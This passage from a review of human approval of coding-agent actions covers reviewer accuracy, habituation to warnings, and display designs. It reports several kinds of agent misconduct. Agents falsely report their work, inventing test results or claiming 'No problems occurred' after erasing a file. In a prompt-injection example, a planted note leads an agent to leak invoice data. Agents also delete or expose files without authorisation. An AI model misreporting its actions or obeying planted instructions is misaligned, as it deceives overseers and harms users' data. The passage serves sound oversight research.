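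The flagging could also distort the result. If 24 sessions of each kind contained serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found. Anthropic published the percentages without the number of sessions behind them, so an outsider can't rule this out. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from actions that a standing rule allowed, without a reviewer approving them at the time.

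The comparison is thus fairly weak evidence that the classifier prevents more harm than human review does. It is better evidence that serious unrequested harm still happens in sessions where a person is supposed to be approving the agent's actions.

### Why practitioners approve

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

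Several interviewees mentioned the large number of requests. One complained that the agent is no longer faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and 33.6% of respondents said they had also become less careful over time. One interviewee often approves requests without much thought because they are rushing to finish something.

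People also approve requests for reasons that have little to do with fatigue. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. One interviewee relies on backups and on Git, which stores earlier versions of a project, to make mistakes recoverable. Approving more readily in these conditions can be sensible. At a 1% base rate, the worked example's reviewer was worth following only if a miss was at least 22 times as bad as a false alarm. When a user can restore a deleted file in a minute, a miss may not be that bad, and approving everything would then be better.

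Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. These habits protect files better than secrets, because reading a credentials file changes nothing on the machine but can leak the credentials, which a backup can't undo. Most practitioners know this in principle, since 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. But players of Wauters's game caught destructive commands far more reliably than commands that exposed credentials. Treating reading as safe would produce that pattern, though we can't tell from the game what players were thinking.

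These are self-reports from volunteers who may have had stronger views about permissions than most people. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than 33.6% have become less careful. The 47.7% who say they read carefully may also include people who would approve a planted command, as 86% of Anthropic's testers did.

### Whether reviewing wears down the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, and so is least prepared for the rare cases that require intervention.

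For coding agents, the argument is that users have to judge the agent's actions while pursuing their own goals, and that plans, tool calls and explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them. Users would then start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They would also become less familiar with the code because the agent writes it, and so get worse at spotting errors. Developers may then worsen this problem by training agents on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training can favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

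Mitchell and colleagues blame design for much of this, because developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and output and treat oversight as a separate matter. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is under way. That explains why the task is harder, but not why people would fail to adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced users could be a form of adaptation.

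There is also little evidence that reviewers at approval gates lose skill over the long term. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on developers' accounts of their own work and on evidence from other settings, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, which are too short for anyone to lose a skill. Fatigue or habit is a more likely cause, and rest might reverse the decline.

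Experts seem to defer to agents even when they aren't fatigued. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so these choices were not mistakes, and a single task can't show skills declining. But reviewers who adopt an agent's reasoning this readily are not judging its actions very independently.

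Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for fatigue and loss of skill. To limit fatigue, employers could enforce breaks and rotate reviewers, and agents could group related actions for a single review. To preserve skill, people could regularly do the underlying work without AI. Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output during ordinary work, and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. This is close to Anthropic's experiment, except that the same person would face many planted items over weeks or months, which would show whether some reviewers are consistently good and whether reviewers get worse with time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on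 the measure without reviewing any better.

The results would matter for Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic has called automated review "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. An organisation that follows the advice needs to know which of its people review carefully. In the practitioners' survey, nearly half of respondents believed that they reviewed carefully.

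## What the reviewer can see when deciding

Even a reviewer who reads every request carefully can't tell apart two actions that look the same on the screen. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent asks to run "make clean && make". What "clean" does depends on the project's Makefile, a file of instructions for routine chores. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the reviewer sees this same request. In one, the command deletes only a folder of generated files, but in the other it deletes the source code and the record of all earlier versions.

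A reviewer who sees only the command will deny the harmful and harmless versions equally often. For this pair, the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, so d′ is 0 and the reviewer's decision gives no information about which version the agent is about to run.

Harmful commands that look just like routine ones also limit the overall catch rate. Suppose they make up 40% of harmful commands, and a reviewer denies 3% of routine-looking commands. Even if the reviewer catches every other harmful command, the catch rate can't exceed about 61%. The user could open the Makefile before answering, but it may call a script that calls another script, or a compiled program that few people could read. Checking this for every request would also use up much of the time the agent saves.

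### Showing effects instead of commands

Wu and colleagues measured how much seeing a command's effects helps a language model acting as the reviewer. They built 102 dangerous tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the model saw the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

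The Caper system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives the model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the network connections it attempted. With this report, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins, for a d′ of about 3.3.

More context without the report was much less useful. When the model saw the whole conversation instead of the command alone, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the share of safe twins it blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. At least part of the drop in harm came from the model blocking more readily.

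People might not read such reports as consistently as a model does. A trial run also can't safely reproduce effects outside the isolated copy. Caper disconnects the copy from the network, so if an agent tried to delete remote branches, the reviewer would see an attempted connection in the report but couldn't confirm which branches would be deleted.

Most users don't get a report of this kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies user review as a contributing cause in 105 of its 290 reports of damaged or leaked files. In 31 of these, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some prompts showed a long chain of commands that was hard to interpret. Others showed a short command that was no clearer, such as "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. The study also describes how "cargo build", an ordinary command for compiling a program,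 could run a malicious component that reads the user's login keys.

In the 31 reports, uninformative prompts contributed to real damage, demonstrated attacks, and weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. The reports can't show how often prompts are uninformative, because people mostly report agents' actions when something goes wrong.

Checking the agent's finished code may not reveal the problem either, since a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some type of action without close review.

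### A permitted step in a forbidden workflow

A request can describe an action completely and still omit what makes it harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file is harmful because of where its contents came from several steps earlier, which the request does not show.

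Most of the gates Wang and colleagues reviewed would not show this, because each approval request covers a single command or call.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The screens were:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
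- a detailed prompt that added the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient
- a chronological log that added the user's original instructions and every earlier event in time order
- a linked ledger that contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant events to the pending action

In the invoice example, the ledger would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent proposes to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether sending it breaks the instruction to send only totals.

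| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | d′ | Bits per answer | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.13 | 16 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.19 | 23 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.24 | 39 s |
| Linked ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.30 | 33 s |

The d′ and bits columns follow from the approval rates. The conventional prompt had a catch rate of 45.0% and a false-alarm rate of 8.3%, and the ledger had rates of 75.8% and 14.2%:

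Conventional prompt: d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26

Linked ledger: d′ = z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.701 − (−1.073) = 1.77

Mutual information is the entropy of the answer minus the part that is noise. It is 0.837 − 0.703 = 0.13 bits for the conventional prompt and 0.993 − 0.693 = 0.30 bits for the ledger. Both figures are for the experiment's base rate of 50%.

People using the ledger were also more willing to deny, with c falling from about 0.75 to 0.19. But at the ledger's false-alarm rate, a lower threshold alone would have raised the catch rate to only about 57%, and they reached 76%. The main benefit was that approvals became more trustworthy, with 38% of approved actions harmful under the conventional prompt and 22% under the ledger. Denials were about equally reliable on both screens, where 84% of denied actions were harmful.

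It is much less certain that the ledger's arrangement of the facts helped. The chronological log held the same facts, so it is the fair comparison. People approved 39 of 120 harmful actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the rate by 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore have made no difference to harmful approvals compared with the log. Nearly three-quarters of the drop from 55.0% to 24.2% appeared with the log alone, so the evidence better supports showing reviewers the instructions and the history than arranging them in a ledger.

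Even with the ledger, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful actions, including 7 of the 40 recognisable from the request itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 whether they had the log or the ledger. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several versions.

The richer screens also took more effort. The median decision took twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and average workload ratings rose from 27 to 43 out of 100. At those speeds, 100 requests would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Volunteers making 12 decisions can probably sustain that effort more easily than someone who approves agent actions all day. The volunteers also knew that harmful proposals were common enough to be worth looking for, whereas habituation could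 reduce the benefit for reviewers in real use.

The experiment also assumed that the ledger was correct. In a separate test, the software behind it identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to decide. A reviewer might rely too much on a ledger that leaves out the crucial step.

### More evidence and false confidence

A fuller record can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies of people checking a web-browsing agent's work. Participants mostly judged finished answers rather than pending actions, but they faced the same difficulty of finding a mistake in a long record.

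The first study used the agent's existing display, which lists each step with summaries and screenshots. Twelve people each gave the agent several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task were wrong. The most common error was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth pass and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three of them noticed.

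In the second study, 12 people tried three ways of summarising the record. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The flowchart may have done badly because it draws attention to the plan, and an agent can carry out a step badly even when the plan is sensible. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

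The final study had 12 new people compare the original display with a new one that combined the checklist and the full record. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one.

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because people rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two under the old one. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. With so few people, all these differences are uncertain, but nothing in the study suggests that the new display helped people catch more wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues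 suspect that its green check marks contributed to the false confidence, because the display showed a requirement as met whenever the agent's record did, even if the record was wrong.

### Code that passes its checks

Programmers face a similar problem when an agent's code passes its automated checks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a visible defect that made the checks fail, and in the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

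Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The study has no comparable rate for visible defects, because participants couldn't hand in their work until the checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified those defects once the checks failed.

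In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they did more than run the required checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed it. For example, one task involved adding up a customer's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. A participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero. In five of the 35 cases, participants saw the revealing result but misread it.

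Expertise seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Confidence was a poor guide, since participants had rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the missed defects that had a confidence rating. Time was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

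Seeing a failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The evidence is weak because the second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, reviewers at a gate where nearly all actions are harmless would get few reminders to look closely.

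### Automation bias and the agent's own account

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for evidence independently. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) used a drift diffusion model to investigate how this happens. The model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until there is enough for one answer. People needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it. But they also gathered evidence faster when its recommendation was correct, so they weren't simply obeying it.

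An agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it. If the same bias applies at an approval gate, reviewers will need more evidence to deny than to approve. That would raise their threshold for denying even if their d′ stayed the same.

The reviewer can also draw on the agent's explanation, but it may be wrong. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log. Some of the file-damage reports describe much worse errors. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. A user who relies on such a summary will judge the next request without knowing anything has gone wrong.

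An agent's explanation helps a reviewer only if it would be different for a harmful action. If an agent asks to delete a colleague's branch that it mistakes for its own, it will describe the deletion as tidying up its own work, just as it would if the branch were its own. A fluent explanation may then make the reviewer more willing to approve without making them better able to tell the two cases apart.

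Hossain and colleagues' ledger takes its facts from a separate record of what the agent did, so it doesn't rely on the agent. They warn that reviewers could come to trust the ledger too much instead, and propose testing this with deliberately wrong summaries. They also cite research showing that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

### Graded risk displays

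An approval gate could also show how likely an action is to be harmful. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a similar idea, called a likelihood alarm display, on people who had to follow a moving target while monitoring a set of numbers. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely the numbers were to contain a signal. The displays could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to the demands on their attention.

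Later experiments found that graded warnings reduce false alarms more reliably than misses. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students decide whether to repair containers in a simulated chemical plant while also doing arithmetic. An automated monitor with a d′ of 1.7 flagged 68 of every 100 containers. Some students saw the same red alarm for every flagged container, and others saw two or three colours indicating how likely a fault was.

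| Display | Share of alarms that were correct | Alarms answered |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | Red 43% | Red 38 of 68 |
| Two colours | Red 88%, yellow 29% | Red 16 of 16, yellow 12 of 52 |
| Three colours | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | Red 16 of 16, amber 12 of 18, yellow 1 of 34 |

The students had no other information about a container, so those with a single colour could only guess which alarms to answer. At these rates, students with one colour would have made about 22 unnecessary repairs, those with two about 10, and those with three about 9. The groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they missed.

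The scoring may partly explain this. Participants lost two points for either a missed fault or an unnecessary repair, so they had little reason to answer a yellow warning, which was usually wrong. At an approval gate where a miss could destroy a database, people might answer more of the weaker warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes a simulator study in which drivers responded inappropriately to fewer unnecessary warnings when the alerts were graded, and trusted the alerts more.

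The students with three colours treated yellow almost like no alarm, so a two-level alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. *Do we really need more stages?* tested this. People and alarm together achieved higher sensitivity with either a four-level alarm (three colours plus an all-clear) or a stricter two-level alarm than with an ordinary two-level alarm. The stricter alarm led to the fewest misses, even though it missed more real problems on its own. People probably took its alarms more seriously because a larger share of them were correct.

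An approval gate could apply the same principle by interrupting the user only for the more suspicious actions, instead of adding a risk rating to every request. But unlike the students, the user of a coding agent often has information the software lacks, and can use it only if the screen also shows what the action would affect.

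## What repeated security warnings do to attention

A screen that shows exactly what an action will do helps only someone who reads it. Since the 2000s, security researchers have measured how closely people read browser warnings, consent dialogs and phone permission requests. Many of those messages have been redesigned or replaced, but the experiments are still useful because they separate the effect of repetition from the effects of tiredness and carelessness. The studies of agent approvals have not done this.

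### Habituation, tiredness and decisions to ignore

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If a later warning is similar, the person pays less attention to it and relies on the model instead. Repetition strengthens the model. A warning that doesn't fit the model gets full attention again. The model also fades during a break from the warnings, so even the old warning regains some of its effect.

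Vance and colleagues distinguish habit from habituation. A habit is an action people have learned to perform on a cue because it got them what they wanted, such as clicking "approve" to get on with their work. Habituation affects whether people take in the request at all.

Tiredness weakens people's responses to everything, including new things, so researchers can test for it by showing people something unfamiliar. A reasoned decision to ignore a warning should depend on the stakes and how often such warnings are right, but not on how the warning looks. Researchers can test for this kind of decision by changing a warning's appearance while keeping its content.

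Habituation lowers a reviewer's d′, while a reasoned decision that most requests aren't worth stopping raises the threshold.

### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people's brains and tracked their eyes for about half an hour a day over five days. Each day, the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary software screens. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed with each showing, for example by gaining a warning symbol or a red background. The researchers also added 20 new images every day to check for fatigue, because a tired person would respond less to those too.

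As warnings were repeated, activity in the brain's visual areas fell and people made fewer fixations, the brief stops that the eyes make when taking in a picture. The researchers estimated that people made about 0.25 fewer fixations on a warning with each repeat, or 0.76 fewer by the fourth showing, and regained about 0.37, roughly half the loss, by the next day. The average fell from 9.1 fixations on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the decline was about a third slower for the warnings that changed.

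People can look at a warning less and still respond safely, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment to see how people respond. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed what the app could do. The instructions told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and students had to pass a quiz on these rules. They saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

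| Appearance of the warning | Forbidden apps rejected at the start | Forbidden apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed each time | 87% | 76% |

In the researchers' statistical model, for students with unchanging warnings, each additional warning lowered the odds of rejecting a forbidden app by about 2.7%. Students saw about 71 warnings each over the three weeks, enough to reduce the odds from 8 to 1 to little better than even. The odds of rejection roughly doubled for a warning that came after a break of at least a day, although this estimate is imprecise.

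The students knew which permissions were forbidden, so anyone who read the list could have spotted one. At the end, they still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They may have stopped reading the warnings, or they may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored them, which Vance and colleagues call the "crying wolf" effect. That effect can't easily explain why the students with changing warnings did 21 points better, because nothing bad happened to them either. It could explain some or all of the 11-point drop within the group that saw changing warnings.

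The analysis covered only apps with forbidden permissions, so it gives a catch rate but no false-alarm rate. Some of the advantage of warnings that changed could come from students becoming warier of every app, including harmless ones.

### Messages that look alike

People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen, if it looks like something they see all the time. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people to sort online pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. The task ended when a different message appeared in place of the score box. Some people saw this message after the first picture, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

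Four of the messages imitated real ones from the Firefox browser. The percentages below follow from the odds that Vance and colleagues published.

| Message | Resemblance to the score box | Accepted after picture 1 | Accepted after picture 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Low | 13% | 8% |
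| Save a program | Low | 3% | 3% |

The evidence of a drop is good for the location request and weaker for the extension, and the drop for the spreadsheet could easily be chance. Vance and colleagues used a fifth message, a picture of a yellow duck, to test for tiredness. People dismissed the duck about as quickly after 15 pictures as after one, but their average response time to the location request fell from about 4.2 seconds to 3.1. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

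*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) found a similar effect in an earlier and much larger experiment, which showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. People were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent.

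*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later study with two field experiments and another round of brain imaging, reports that habituation to routine notifications can carry over to security warnings even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when warnings looked different or required a different response.

### Browser warnings in ordinary use

Laboratory studies had suggested that browser warnings were almost useless, but people heeded most kinds in ordinary use. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured the click-through rate, which is how often users continued to a site despite a warning. The data covered more than 25 million warnings in May and June 2013 and came from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it. An SSL warning means that the browser can't verify a site's identity.

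| Warning | Firefox click-through | Chrome click-through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but SSL warnings were often false alarms, because a badly configured website triggers the same message as an attack. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites set off false warnings.

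Users who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning decided faster than those who turned back. Nearly half (47%) of those who continued did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds. Users also responded fastest to the most common type of error and clicked through it most often:

| SSL error in Chrome | Share of SSL warnings | Click-through | Time by which about half had responded |
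|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown certificate issuer | 56% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| Certificate for a different site name | 25% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

Habituation would produce this result, but familiarity with particular websites could too. A site whose certificate has an unknown issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it. An expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked before, so the warning is more surprising.

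Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates comes from how often each repeats a warning. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. That person would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Claude Code's 97% approval rate likewise depends on how many repeated requests users have already stopped with standing rules.

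Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people toward the safe choice. After the redesign shipped in Chrome 37, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. Warnings can therefore be effective even when people see them often. But the design can encourage people to turn back whether or not there is an attack, so much of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for turning back rather than a higher d′.

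Extra clicks deterred users less than Chrome's designers had expected. Continuing past Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users continued more often. Of the Firefox users who opened the final dialog to override an SSL warning, 85% confirmed. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary.

Extra clicks affect people's choices more when they care less about the outcome. *Designing Consent* (2026), a field experiment with cookie banners, found that hiding options behind extra clicks strongly affected which ones people chose. Without such manipulation, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. A developer who wants an agent to finish a job is probably more like someone determined to reach a website than someone dismissing a cookie banner, so an extra "are you sure?" may have little effect.

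### Permissions that few people read or understood

Android used to list an app's permissions before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 people and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only about 17% of each group paid attention to permissions during installation, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know that permissions existed.

Attention alone would not have solved the problem, since only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A reviewer can likewise read "python3 setup.py" carefully and still not know what the file does.

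In 2015, Android began asking for sensitive permissions while an app was running, so a request could appear when the user tried to do something, such as take a photo. This timing makes it easier to see why the app needs the permission, but refusing gets in the way of what the user is trying to do.

### Dialogs that force attention

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes "attractors", dialog features designed to make the deciding fact harder to miss. Some only highlight the important text, while others temporarily block the risky option to redirect people's attention to that text.

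In one of the three experiments, people answered the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession before its content changed. According to Vance and colleagues' review, only 14% noticed the change immediately. People whose dialogs kept them from answering right away were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog, so the benefit lasted through at least a short burst of repetition.

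A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), compared four levels of exposure. When the dialog appeared more often, the proportion of people who immediately noticed a change fell to about a third.

These experiments each lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people would learn, after a few weeks, to sit through a forced delay without reading. Someone might use a five-second wait to check their messages, for example. Making reviewers enter the fact that the decision depends on should stay effective for longer. They could have to type the name of the branch that the agent wants to delete, much as some sign-in systems make users enter a number from another screen. But reviewers could still copy the name without considering whether the branch should be deleted.

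A simpler method is to make the response less automatic. Vance and colleagues describe a 2007 laboratory study of a dialog that moved its buttons to random positions. In risky situations, people ignored this dialog less often than they ignored a conventional warning.

### The case for ignoring warnings

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users are often right to reject security advice. Following the advice takes time, and the experts who give it rarely account for that time. Herley estimated that if people spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the time lost would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses. He also argued that nearly all certificate warnings were false alarms.

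The same reasoning applies to approval gates. Suppose that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds longer than approving it by reflex, that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that reading catches half of the harmful requests that reflex would let through. Reading 1,000 requests then takes about five and a half extra hours and prevents half a harmful action on average, so preventing one takes about 11 hours. That is worthwhile if the harm would be losing a company's database, but not if it would be having to restore a file from a backup. If one request in 100 were harmful, preventing one harmful action would take about an hour.

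Browser users seem to weigh the circumstances of a warning. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had not visited before, but responded less predictably to warnings about sites they knew. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users for their reasons just after they had responded to a real warning, and the reasons varied with the site and context. In Akhawe and Felt's data, 21% of Firefox users who opened the final SSL dialog unticked the option to trust the site permanently, which someone clicking without looking would have left ticked.

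Surveys of people's reasons for ignoring warnings can miss habituation, because it happens without awareness. Someone who barely looked at a warning may still give a sensible reason for ignoring it. Herley's argument also can't explain the three-week app experiment, where changing only the warnings' appearance made a difference of 21 points. The effort of reading a warning and the danger of the app were the same in both groups.

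A sensible response to warnings can also become a habit. Vance and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which people remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and did the same with new ones, even when the risk or context had changed. A developer may correctly decide that reading every request to run tests wastes time, then approve a dangerous command because it appears in the same box.

Herley's calculation also assumes that the person who saves the time bears the loss. A developer who approves deleting a remote branch saves a few seconds, but a colleague may lose a week's work. For that developer, approving by reflex could be rational even when it is bad for the company overall.

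### How approval requests differ from security warnings

The low click-through rates for malware warnings are a poor guide to how often people would stop a dangerous agent action. Browsers show these warnings based on evidence that a site is dangerous, whereas coding agents often request approval simply because an action belongs to a category, such as running a shell command. Most of these requests are for harmless actions, so they are more like the score boxes in the Batman experiment than like malware warnings.

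Approval requests also come much faster. The students in the app experiment saw about five warnings a day, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50 requests in a session. The planted command appeared in the same box that the testers had been dismissing. These conditions are close to ideal for habituation, which may partly explain why the testers blocked fewer commands later in a session. Changing how some of the late commands look would help to test this, because testers who were tired rather than habituated would probably miss those too.

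The user's own task triggers the request, so the user knows what they asked for and can spot an action that doesn't belong, whereas few people can judge a website's certificate. But the user also expects requests to appear as the agent works, and a denial may hold up the job, while someone who turns back from a suspicious website can often find what they need elsewhere.

Approval requests also vary more in their text than most security warnings do, because each one contains a particular command. This could slow habituation if people look at the command. But the app warnings shown to the students also listed different permissions each time, and the students' catch rate still fell to 55% when the design stayed the same.

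Changing the design at random would probably help for a while, though nobody knows how long 16 variations would keep working at 50 requests an hour. Reserving a distinctive design for requests that software flags as suspicious would be more useful, because the change would then indicate risk. But people might come to treat the ordinary box as a sign of safety, and every planted command that Anthropic's classifier missed would then have appeared in that box.

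## What clinical alerts show about routine overriding

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors only when a rule flags an order as possibly dangerous, much as a selective approval gate would. Doctors still override most of these alerts and go ahead with the order unchanged. Researchers have checked samples of these overrides against patients' records, so we know more about how often overrides are mistakes than about how often approvals of agents' actions are.

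### From the order to the override

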